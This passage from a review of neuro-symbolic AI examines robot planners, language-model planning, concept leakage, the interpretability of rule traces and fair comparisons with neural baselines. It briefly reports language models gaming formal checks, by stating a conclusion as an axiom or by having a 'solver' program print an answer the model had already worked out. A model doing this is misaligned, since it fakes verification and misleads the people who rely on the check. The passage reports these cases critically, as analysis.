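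The system meets the criterion of Mättas and colleagues, because explicit rules take part in its decisions. But it has no ontology and no predicates for the objects in a scene, and it does not search for a plan. The steps come from the wording of the instruction, so the grammar would not add a step to open a closed drawer. The gripper rule also cannot distinguish a bowl from a mug.

Zhu and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed on the long tasks, where the full version succeeded 40.6 per cent of the time.

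| Part removed | Success, per cent |
|---|---|
| Gripper rule | 39.0 |
| Grammar and pointer, during use | 38.0 |
| Further training on the robot's own successes | 28.2 |
| Step-by-step instructions to the network | 0.0 |

The symbolic parts that run during use add less than 3 points. The gripper rule mainly makes the pointer more accurate. With the rule, 68 per cent of the pointer's moves matched real progress in the task, against 23 per cent without it. The step-by-step instructions seem to matter much more, probably because they let the network learn "pick up" from every task that includes it. The zero in the last row may exaggerate their effect, since the original network averaged about 30 per cent on these tasks over three training runs.

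Two other results suggest that NS-VLA's success comes mostly from the network. In one test, Zhu and colleagues reworded the instruction about the bowl, and the grammar missed the step of closing the drawer. The robot still completed the task, presumably because the network also received the full instruction. On the real robot, NS-VLA led by the same 20 points on tasks that only involved picking something up. These tasks have one step, so there is no sequence to track, and NS-VLA would behave exactly like the original network if the two had identical weights. Its lead on them must therefore come from differences in training or from chance.

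In *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose a more symbolic design, in which a graph records which steps depend on others, what must be true before each step and whether a robot or a person should do it. For example, the robot could wait for a person to spray a board before wiping it. They have tested only a visual aid that marks the right place in the camera image, and the robot completed all 25 trials with it. They have not yet tested the graph as part of the complete system.

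### Language models as planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that the strongest language models can now plan reliably without a symbolic planner, contrary to what researchers had long argued about language models. They created 360 new tasks in eight domains from a recent planning competition, such as stacking blocks and delivering goods. The largest block-stacking task had 477 blocks. The language models received each task in PDDL and could not use any tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task on one processor core.

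Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name with a random string. This does not affect a classical planner, just as renaming Pedestrian to K7 would not affect a reasoner. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

| System | Type | Meaningful names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar | Classical planner | 227 | 227 |
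| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |

Meaningful names still help language models somewhat, but they made little difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro. In its reasoning, it often recognised four of the domains despite the random names, so it may have benefited from similar tasks in its training data. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks than with the original names.

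The models can also produce very long plans. GPT-5 found a valid one with 1,729 steps, which weakens the argument that small errors must ruin long chains of reasoning, at least for tasks with repetitive steps.

These results weaken the case for using symbolic methods to find plans more than the case for using them to check plans. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a symbolic validator and counted only those that passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and a user without a validator might not notice the failures. Classical planners are designed to return only valid plans. They also use far less computing power and remain clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

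The two approaches are good at different tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 sandwich-making tasks, while the best classical planner solved 31. On planetary-rover tasks, Gemini solved 16 and the best planner solved 34. Running Gemini and all three planners on every task, and keeping any plan that passed the validator, would have solved at least 282 tasks.

A frontier model might therefore need less help than the small models in Albinhassan and colleagues' household agent. But each of the 360 tasks began with a complete and correct description of the objects, actions and starting state. A robot must get much of that description from its cameras, so a better planner would not have helped it find the fork on the tabletop.

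## Whether hybrid systems are easier to interpret

When the household agent overlooks a fork on a tabletop, its log contains no fact about a fork. A developer reading the log can tell that the planner was not at fault, but not why the vision model missed the fork. Most explanations from hybrid systems likewise show how the symbols led to the answer but not how the network produced the symbols.

### What a rule trace contains

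In the driving example, a full trace lists the concept values, the stopping rule and the answer. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so the trace is faithful to the symbolic step. A network trained with a semantic loss has no such trace, because it applies no rules when it runs.

Marra and colleagues regard hybrids as typically "interpretable by design" when two conditions hold. First, the symbolic reasoning must not be too complex. A person can follow a sum over the four combinations of two concepts, but not one over the combinations of 30. Second, the symbols must mean the same thing in the network as they do to the people who wrote the rules, which is not the case when the network has learned a reasoning shortcut.

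If both conditions hold, users can also correct a wrong symbol, run the rules again and use the correction for further training. But users can't confirm from a trace that the meanings match, because the trace looks the same whether or not the symbols are correctly grounded.

### Explaining both parts

In *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue that adding rules can make a system harder to explain, because the network remains opaque and people must also understand how it interacts with the rules. They propose working backwards from the answer, explaining the symbolic part first and then only the network outputs that mattered.

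They use abductive explanations. For a system κ and an input v, this is a set S of input features such that

if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v), for every possible input x,

and no smaller part of S has this property. In other words, the features in S guarantee the answer whatever the other features are. If a car stops when both a red light and a pedestrian are present, "red light" alone is an abductive explanation, and so is "pedestrian" alone. A system that reports only the red light gives a correct explanation but leaves out the pedestrian.

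In one of their examples, a system sees six handwritten bits, reads them as the binary numbers 000 and 101, and answers that the first is not greater than the second. The method explains this in two steps:

1. A solver finds the smallest set of bits that settles the answer. Two are enough. The first number starts with 0, so it is at most 3, and the second starts with 1, so it is at least 4.
2. A tool for verifying neural networks finds, for each of these two bits, a minimal set of pixels that guarantees the network's reading.

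Paul and colleagues also tested the method on a puzzle in which a system receives a grid of 25 cells and computes the shortest path that avoids ghosts. They compared the method with SHAP, a common technique that estimates how much each input contributed to an answer. The table gives averages.

| Explanation method | Cells used | Pixels used | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first, then formal explanation of the network | 18% | 16% | 8 minutes |
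| Rules first, then SHAP on the network | 18% | 17% | 1 second |
| SHAP on the whole hybrid | 100% | 5% | 21 hours |
| SHAP on a purely learned network | 100% | 70% | 5 minutes |

SHAP applied to the whole hybrid used the fewest pixels, but they were scattered over every cell, and Paul and colleagues could not make sense of them. A hybrid is therefore easier to explain only if the explanation method uses its structure.

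The formal method has so far worked only on very small networks. The network that read the bits had two hidden layers of ten nodes each, and the purely learned networks in the comparison were too large for the verification tool. The method also requires the network to process each input separately, so it does not apply to a network that takes in a whole street scene at once. Even a formal guarantee does not show that the symbols are grounded correctly.

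### Using traces to find faults

Stein and colleagues' example of the misread cylinder shows how a trace can help with debugging. The question identified the cylinder by its size relative to a yellow metal cube, so the wrong answer, "rubber", could have come from any of several steps. The recorded symbols traced the error to one misread material. Stein and colleagues argue that a language model's written reasoning is less useful for debugging because nothing guarantees that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

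This is a single illustration, and they did not measure how often traces help developers or how much time traces save. In another of their examples, a trained hybrid classified a large blue sphere as small but still answered correctly, because the program ignored the sphere. A developer who reads traces only after wrong answers would miss this error.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a more serious fault in agents that play the video game Pong. Their system starts from a list of objects and their positions, and fixed functions calculate relations such as distance and speed. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations. A program then converts the network into a decision tree that plays in its place, so every move has a readable reason. In a skiing game, for example, the agent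 turned right because its horizontal distance from the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

In Pong, the tree chose moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues then found that the game makes the opponent follow the ball with a short delay. The vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation above 0.99, so the agent could play well by following the opponent.

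To test this explanation, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play. Ordinary deep networks failed in the same way, although maps of the image areas that influenced their decisions had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested a sensible strategy. When the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects, the agent learned to play both versions of the game.

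The hybrid learned the same bad strategy as the networks despite its explicit tree, but the tree gave people a specific hypothesis to test and a simple way to fix the problem. The agent had an unusual advantage because its object list came almost without error from the game's memory. If a robot relied on a camera, its traces would also contain misread symbols.

*Right for the Right Concept* (2020) also found that an uncorrected hybrid relied on misleading patterns in its training data. It describes a remedy that penalises explanations during training when they differ from the correct ones. After its symbolic explanations were corrected, the hybrid was much more accurate on test images than an ordinary image network with corrected visual explanations.

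### Information hidden in concept values

A concept value can contain more information than its name suggests. Researchers call this concept leakage and have studied it mainly in concept bottleneck models, where a learned layer derives the answer from the concepts.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. One network learned two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct answer for both was always "no". A second network then had to predict whether each digit was odd, using only the first network's probabilities for those two concepts. The concepts should have been useless for this, leaving accuracy at 50 per cent, but the second network reached 69 per cent.

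It could do so because a probability depends on how close an image is to the boundary between "yes" and "no". For example, the probability for "is a 4" might be 0.02 for a 9 and 0.001 for a 0. Both round to "no", but the difference helps tell the digits apart. The first network had trained without labels for odd and even, so leakage can occur even when a network doesn't learn concepts and answers together.

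*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as

H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the answer, c the yes-or-no concept values, ĉ the probabilities, and H the remaining uncertainty. In the digit experiment, c is the same for every image, so H(y | c) is 1 bit. An accuracy of 69 per cent is possible only if the probabilities reduce the uncertainty to about 0.89 bits or less, so the leakage is at least 0.11 bits.

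Leakage can be much larger when a schema lacks a concept that the task needs. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent properties were present, but the model had concepts for only two of them. They measured AUC, the probability that a random "yes" case gets a higher score than a random "no" case, with ties counting as half. The true values of the two concepts gave an AUC of 0.875, while the model's values gave 0.999, because they also contained information about the third property. That property decides the answer in half of all cases, but an explanation based on the named concepts would not mention it.

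Fixed rules allow less leakage because they use each value in only one way, but they don't eliminate it. Suppose the training data for the driving example include images labelled "stop" because a tree has fallen across the road. The schema has no concept for obstacles, so the extractor can fit these labels only by reporting a red light or a pedestrian.

Leakage is easy to overlook because it does not lower accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes testing for it by training one simple classifier to predict the answer from the true concept labels and another to predict it from the model's concept values. If the second classifier predicts better, the concept values contain information that the labels don't.

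Rounding concepts to "yes" or "no" removes much of the leakage. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), it brought accuracy back down to about 50 per cent on tasks where the concepts were uninformative. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that a moderate number of rounded concepts can together still reveal more than expected. Rounding also discards the uncertainty that lets a probabilistic reasoning layer stop for two doubtful hazards.

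*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful. People can rarely list every concept a task needs, and a model without the concept "scales" may be unable to recognise reptiles unless other concepts carry that information. The paper therefore proposes training models to give good answers even after people have set every concept to its true value, so that corrections still work.

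This is a good argument for models that use concepts as hints. It is weaker when an explanation has to account for a decision, for example after an accident. If a model decides only from a few rounded concepts, those concepts account for its decision, although the model may make more mistakes. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore goes too far in replying that no model with an incomplete set of concepts can fully explain its predictions.

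A low leakage score does not guarantee a good explanation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four kinds of concept model, with one training run each. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11 for leakage of information about the answer, and the fourth scored 0.002. The fourth scored so low because it predicts the answer directly from the image, and its concepts play no part in the prediction.

### Whether traces help people

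Few controlled studies have tested whether rule traces help people predict or correct a hybrid system's behavior. The closest ones are small or test something slightly different.

In *Bridging the Gap* (2020), 19 of 20 people shown two explanations of why an alternative plan would not work chose the one that named a missing precondition. However, a program had produced these explanations after the fact for a system without readable symbols. People's preference for an explanation also doesn't show that they can use it.

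*Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (2022) came closer to testing whether people can use explanations. Participants judged a text's sentiment from an explanation, and the study measured how well their judgements matched the model's prediction. Logical rules led to better agreement than explanations from a linear model, but only three people took part.

*RuleMatrix* (2018) gave nine people a list of 20 rules extracted from a model. They answered most questions about the model's behaviour correctly and took about 15 minutes to complete 12 tasks. The result shows that people can read such a list, but not that it works better than another kind of explanation.

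*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested how errors in explanations affect understanding. A model classified data by peaks or troughs in a curve, and the explanations highlighted parts of the curve with varying correctness.

| Correctness of the explanations | People who stated the model's rule correctly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14 |
| 85% | 17 |
| 70% | 4 |
| 55% | 2 |

Of the 14 people in the first row, 12 could also predict at least 80 per cent of the model's answers. People therefore coped with some errors, but few understood the model once explanations were only 70 per cent correct. Although the model was not a hybrid and its explanations were visual, the result is a reason for concern about hybrids with poor concepts, such as DeepProbLog in the simulated street scenes. A reader who trusted its symbols would often be wrong about what the car had detected.

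### Measured and claimed results

Research on hybrid systems offers less evidence for interpretability than for performance. Mättas and colleagues label each result in their survey by the evidence behind it. The totals below count the labels in their tables on understandability and performance, and a paper can count more than once.

| Evidence | Understandability | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Measured in an experiment | 41 | 127 |
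| Formally proved or checked | 6 | 8 |
| Claimed without a test | 29 | 5 |
| Not evaluated | 7 | 0 |

Experiments support about half of the results on understandability and about nine in ten of those on performance. Even studies that measured understandability may not have tested people. Mättas and colleagues recommend changing an input, a symbol or a stored fact and checking that the explanation and the answer change together as the rules predict. They also recommend testing whether people can use the explanation for a task such as finding errors. A network that does not use the rule printed beside its decisions could fail the first test, because changing the printed symbol would not affect the decision.

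In *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Zhang and Sheng (2024) reviewed 191 studies and concluded that the gains in explainability were "less evident than imagined". They put 74 studies in the least explainable of five categories, 110 in the next, and only 7 in the other three combined. Their standard is strict. They put a system by Marconato and colleagues in the lowest category, even though it reasons with explicit rules, because people cannot inspect how a network produces its concepts. Almost any hybrid that learns to perceive will score poorly by that standard, so the count mostly confirms that rules do not make the network itself readable.

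### Rules extracted afterwards

Rules extracted from a purely learned network can have high fidelity, meaning they nearly always give the same answer as the network, even if they don't describe how the network works.

In ordinary games of Pong, for example, the positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle are so closely correlated that "follow the ball" and "follow the opponent's paddle" lead to almost the same moves. Both rules would therefore have high fidelity for an agent that watches only the opponent. Testing them on more ordinary games would not show which rule is right, but hiding the opponent's paddle does.

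The decision tree in that study also came from a network, but it replaced the network in choosing the agent's moves. The path through the tree is therefore a faithful explanation of each move. If the network had kept choosing the moves and the tree had been used only to explain them, each path would have been a guess about how the network chose.

### Interpreting the network itself

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the computation inside a neural network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes a cycle in which researchers break a network into parts, propose what each part does and test the proposal by changing the network's internal values.

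A major obstacle is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that separates these features. It approximates the first network's internal activity h as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where each d is a direction that stands for one feature and each f is that feature's strength. Most of the strengths are zero for any given input, so people can examine the few that remain. Researchers then look for circuits, the parts of a network that work together to produce a behaviour. In an example from Sawant and Krejčí, a language model's features for "Michael Jordan" and "sport" combine into one for a discussion of basketball.

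Unlike a rule trace, this kind of analysis can explain how a network arrived at a symbol. But the explanation is approximate, and whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce may have influenced the answer. People also have to work out what each feature means, usually from the inputs that activate it, and they can be wrong about this, just as they can about what a hybrid's symbol detects.

In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) argues that these tools are poorly suited to systems that act in the world. They often require too much computation to run inside a deployed model, and attempts to correct a model's behaviour through its internal features have been unreliable. Yang prefers systems that expose readable intermediate values before they commit to an action. For example, a customer-service system could calculate a refund as an explicit amount that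 a person could check or change before the system pays it. The later steps use that amount, so changing it is certain to affect them.

This is a good reason to use explicit symbols for decisions that someone must approve. But Yang offers no experiment and acknowledges that most existing hybrids have small networks and work only in narrow domains.

The two approaches can work together, and Marra and colleagues suggest using circuits to study the part of a hybrid that its rules don't explain. In the driving example, the trace would show that "red light" made the car stop, and analyzing the network could test whether that symbol depends on the lamp or on the people crossing.

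## Whether hybrid systems are more reliable when conditions change

A rule trace can help a developer find out why a self-driving car with a hybrid system failed to stop in fog, but it can't show whether a car with a purely learned system would have stopped. To find that out, the developer has to compare the two systems under changed conditions.

Marra and colleagues treat the claim that hybrids generalise better beyond their training data as a hypothesis with some encouraging results. Hybrids have outperformed neural baselines on longer additions than those they were trained on, and on the Tower of Hanoi with more disks than in training. Both tests suit a rule-based system because the rules still held and only the size of the task changed. Fog or a new camera changes the network's input, and the rules do not help the network interpret that input.

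Stein and colleagues added slight noise to images of handwritten digits. On sums of five digits, the noise was enough to make their trained hybrid perform worse than their prompted one, even though both used a program.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both systems should receive the same inputs. If a program reads the exact distance to an obstacle and a network gets only a camera image, the program may perform better because of its sensor. Both should also have the same knowledge in some form. A network cannot execute a rule, but developers can supply the rule as text in a prompt, as training examples or through the reward. Tuan and Sanyal gave business agents the knowledge as plain text, which worked about as well as the ontology.

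Unequal tuning can also distort comparisons. Suppose two methods are equally good, and their scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. If researchers run one method once and report the best of three runs of the other, the second will look about 0.85 points better on average. With the best of nine runs, the false advantage grows to about 1.5 points.

The learned baseline should be current, because a hybrid that beats a 2022 model may lose to a 2026 model. The test should measure accuracy as well as validity, because the hybrid will break fewer rules even if it no longer recognises pedestrians.

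### Rule violations in road scenes

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) adds 243 logical requirements to a dataset of 22 driving videos. The dataset has 41 labels for the type, action and location of each road user or traffic light. Most of the requirements forbid a pair of labels, such as a red and a green light in the same bounding box. Others limit which road users can perform an action. For example, anything crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Together, the requirements allow about 5 million of the 2⁴¹ (about 2.2 trillion) possible combinations of labels.

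Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six detectors without the requirements. A detector assigns a label when its score for that label exceeds a threshold. At every threshold they plotted, from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90 per cent of predictions broke at least one requirement. All six detectors sometimes labelled a traffic light both red and green.

The 90 per cent figure overstates the problem, because many of the violations were probably missing labels rather than contradictions. Two of the requirements are that every box must contain an agent and that every agent except a traffic light must have a location. A box with no labels breaks both. Most predictions broke about two requirements, and the violation rate reached 99 per cent at the highest threshold, where detectors assign the fewest labels. A missing label can still be dangerous if the unlabelled agent is a pedestrian.

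The researchers then used the requirements to add a fuzzy-logic penalty during training and, separately, to correct finished predictions with a solver, which took about a millisecond. The table gives accuracy as mean average precision, from 0 to 100, averaged over the six detectors. A detection counts only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes covers at least half of their combined area, or three quarters under the stricter threshold. The penalty rows use the fuzzy logic that did best at the half-overlap threshold.

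| Version | Half overlap | Three-quarters overlap |
|---|---|---|
| No requirements | 29.57 | 15.30 |
| Correction that changes the fewest labels | 29.30 | 15.21 |
| Correction that changes unreliable labels first | 29.64 | 15.35 |
| Penalty in training | 30.25 | 15.55 |
| Penalty, then correction of unreliable labels | 30.35 | 15.62 |

Correction ensured that every prediction met the requirements but hardly changed accuracy. The penalty raised accuracy slightly but did not significantly reduce the number of predictions that broke a requirement. The accuracy gain is uncertain because the researchers reported the best of three penalty weights for each detector but had only one version of it without a penalty.

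ROAD-R does not test how systems perform when conditions change. Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only requirements that every label in the dataset satisfied, so enforcing them on these videos could never exclude the right answer. If a horse were crossing the road, however, the rule about pedestrians and cyclists would exclude the correct label.

Researchers have continued to use the dataset. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024), for example, uses the same labels and requirements. But the violation rates from 2022 are for detectors built on ResNet50, an image network from 2015, so they are poor evidence of how often a current vision model would break the same rules, especially if its prompt included them.

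### Programs against neural policies

A policy, or method for choosing actions, can be a neural network or a readable program. Several studies between 2018 and 2021 reported that programs performed better than neural networks in unfamiliar settings. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, repeated the main comparisons and traced much of the difference to what they call "variables we failed to control".

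One comparison used the racing simulator TORCS. A network completed its training track in 54 seconds and a program took 61, but the network crashed on both new tracks and the program finished them. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the program was safer because it was slower. For a car with speed V, heading error θ and distance d from the centre line, the reward was

V(β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|).

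When the car points straight along the track, going faster increases the reward as long as the car's distance from the centre, |d|, is less than β. The original experiments used β = 1. Rajabpour and colleagues halved it, so that going faster increased the reward only when the car was closer to the centre.

With the cautious reward, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the training track. Of those 13, 76 per cent also completed one new track and 69 per cent completed the other. On a harder training track, 4 of 15 networks succeeded, and all four completed both of its test tracks. Networks can therefore generalise here, though training them was unreliable. A developer could discard the networks that failed in training, but could not tell from training which of the rest would crash on a new track, as about a quarter did. All three programs in the original study completed the new tracks.

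In Karel, a grid world, agents trained on grids of at most 12 × 12 cells and were then tested on grids of 100 × 100. The programs could sense only neighbouring cells, while one of the original networks received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues trained a simple network on the neighbouring cells and the agent's last action. The table gives average returns on the large grids, out of a maximum of 1.

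| Task | Program | Network, whole grid | Recurrent network, neighbouring cells | Simple network, neighbouring cells and last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The simple network matched or beat the program on every task. Seeing only nearby cells helps an agent learn "follow the right-hand wall", which works in a maze of any size. But this restricted view was not enough by itself, since the recurrent network also had it and failed. Recurrent networks have a memory but are harder to train, and a simpler network did not need that memory once it was given the last action.

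A parking task gave a less clear result. The agent had to drive out of a space between two cars, and the gaps in the test were narrower than those in training. Networks succeeded in 86 per cent of training attempts and 18 per cent of test attempts, while the programs' success rate fell from 26 to 16 per cent. The programs' rate fell less, but it was much lower to begin with. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 networks did. Someone who can test many candidates and keep the best would therefore prefer the programs, although the average network was slightly more successful in the test.

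Rajabpour and colleagues do not rule out an advantage for programs, and argue that researchers should test tasks that need a data structure such as a queue, which networks struggle to learn. In a maze with few walls, a language model that wrote and revised programs arrived at breadth-first search, a standard algorithm. The program solved mazes of 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 cells, while recurrent networks averaged returns of about 0.1 on both.

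That comparison does not meet the standard they applied to earlier work. The language model had probably seen breadth-first search many times in its training data, while the networks started with no knowledge. The algorithm also assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells. The result shows that a correct general algorithm works at any size, but a fairer comparison would be with a language model that chose the moves itself.

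### Translating problems into logic

A language model can answer a logic problem directly or translate it into a formal language for a solver to answer. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) notes that a translation can run and still encode the wrong problem.

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, list common mistranslations, such as a lost negation, an omitted premise or an invented clause. Sometimes the sentence itself is ambiguous. "Every student read a book" can mean either

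∀y (Student(y) → ∃x (Book(x) ∧ Read(y, x)))

or

∃x (Book(x) ∧ ∀y (Student(y) → Read(y, x))).

If Ann and Bob are students, only the second formula implies that they have read a book in common. A worse mistake, listed in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), is to state the conclusion as an axiom, which makes the proof valid whatever the premises are.

Solvers helped older models most on puzzles with many combinations to search. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, report that GPT-4o solved 9 per cent of hard logic-grid puzzles directly and 62 per cent by writing a program, with one example to follow. On questions that depend on unstated everyday knowledge, it scored 82 per cent directly and 27 per cent by writing a program.

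Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, weakened the case for solvers. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles and on scheduling meetings and trips. Answering directly did better than translating the problem into a program for a solver in 12 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and task, even though the translating systems could revise a failed program up to five times. Most of the errors in meaning the researchers examined were wrongly written constraints, such as a start time recorded as an end time. Translation also became less accurate as problems gained constraints, even though the solver did the searching.

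Results from 2026 are more favourable to solvers on some tasks. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked models to schedule actions that take different lengths of time and can overlap. When models planned directly, accuracy fell from 96 to 5 per cent as the number of actions rose from 5 to 100. When they translated the problems for CP-SAT, a solver for scheduling constraints, accuracy was still 83 per cent at 100 actions. But translation into PDDL2.1, a version of PDDL that handles time, averaged only 5 per cent and solved no problems with 80 or more actions, mostly because the models left out goals and dependencies. Using a solver helped only when the model could consistently write the solver's input language.

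Zhang and colleagues also changed kitchen tasks partway through a plan, for example by adding a dish. The accuracy of CP-SAT translation fell from 98.8 per cent on fixed tasks to 46.1 per cent on changed ones, compared with 23.9 per cent for direct planning on the changed tasks. Translation accuracy recovered to 84.5 per cent when the system updated only the constraints that the change affected. Explicit constraints help here because a program can replace one and keep the rest.

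These tests used fast, inexpensive models such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, and allowed the translating systems up to three rewrites. A schedule counted as correct only if it was the shortest possible. The fall to 5 per cent therefore does not reflect a general limit of language models. Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 could write much longer valid plans.

In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) tried an intermediate approach in which a model proposes a proof and a verdict of true, false or uncertain, and a theorem prover checks each step separately. If the verdict is uncertain, the prover tries to prove the statement or its negation from the premises and the steps that passed. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, for five current models on four sets of logic problems.

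| Method | FOLIO | ProverQA | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 80.0 | 65.4 | 83.2 | 95.2 |
| Short reasoning, then answer | 80.9 | 65.0 | 87.0 | 99.5 |
| Translation of the whole problem | 77.5 | 71.5 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| Step-by-step checking | 88.4 | 78.8 | 96.8 | 100.0 |

Whole-problem translation did worst on FOLIO, whose sentences people wrote in varied English, and best on ProofWriter, whose problems are easier to put into logic. Checking steps separately helps because one bad translation no longer spoils the whole problem. Across all four sets, the prover's changes to "uncertain" verdicts corrected 326 answers and made 19 correct answers wrong. However, the system keeps every "true" or "false" verdict without proving it, so it loses the guarantee that people use solvers to get. The direct baseline also used only short reasoning, and Canoğlu and Qara did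 not test whether longer reasoning would close the gap.

Models also do not always keep translating separate from solving. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 attempts by reasoning models told to translate a problem and leave the solving to a program. In 85 per cent of the attempts, the model worked on the solution itself before writing the program. About 9 per cent of the programs that ran took some or all of their answer from that earlier work.

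When the model's working gave a wrong answer, 19 programs simply printed it, and even among the 84 that searched for themselves, 37 reached the same wrong answer. The model had probably misread the problem once and used that reading in both its working and its program. Agreement between a model and its solver is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent systems. The researchers nearly eliminated the model's extra solving, without reducing accuracy, by replacing the problem's values with placeholders until the program ran.

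Clark and Katz check translations against an independent, hand-built grammar of English. Their system accepts a formula only if it is logically equivalent to a reading that the grammar allows, and it abstains when it cannot decide. With this filter, every answer the solver gave was correct. This result excludes the problems on which the system abstained, and a grammar cannot be used to detect errors in interpreting camera images.

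### How the literature counts reliability

Mättas and colleagues use the same evidence labels for reliability as for performance and understandability. They define reliability to include robustness, validity, safety and verifiability, so a study can be labelled "measured" for counting broken rules on familiar data, as *ROAD-R* did, without changing the conditions. A proof about a shield can be labelled "formal" even if it assumes perfect perception. The labels identify the kind of evidence a study offers and do not rate its baseline.

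How reviewers select studies also limits the conclusions. The survey coded 152 papers, prioritized those with an evaluation, and excluded work on purely neural systems. It mentions findings that language models lose accuracy when the symbols in a mathematics problem change, but leaves them out of its tables because they do not involve a hybrid. This is the right decision, since a network's failure is not evidence that a hybrid would have succeeded.

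Earlier reviews addressed different questions. Zhang and Sheng examined explainability and found less improvement than advocates had expected. According to Mättas and colleagues, Colelough and Regli's 2025 systematic review included only studies with published code. Public code makes results easier to check but doesn't ensure that comparisons are fair.

Old baselines can make a hybrid look better than it is. *SymbolLKG* (2026) reports that its hybrid scored 71.4 per cent on FOLIO and 73.6 per cent on ProofWriter, against 70.6 and 68.1 per cent for a language model that reasons in words. The inexpensive models in Canoğlu and Qara's test averaged 80.9 and 87.0 per cent with short reasoning alone, about 10 and 19 points above that language model. The two studies may have used different questions, but the gaps suggest that a current baseline would have beaten the hybrid on both sets.

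Studies can also score direct planners and hybrid systems differently. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026), direct planners had to produce a working plan, and they scored 20 per cent or less with 30 blocks. The symbolic planner ran out of time on larger problems, so the study compared the translated files with correct ones instead. One model's translations reached 100 per cent at 100 blocks by this measure, although the symbolic planner had not produced a plan in the time allowed.

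Publication bias is harder to measure, because nobody can count the unpublished comparisons. In most of the studies in this section, researchers tested a system they had designed themselves, and a new hybrid that loses to a prompt is difficult to publish. The re-examination of programmatic policies changed the result on several tasks. Amonkar and colleagues had no new hybrid to promote, and their 2025 comparison favoured direct answers. Two cases are too few to show how large the bias is, but they are a reason to discount small leads reported only by a system's designers.
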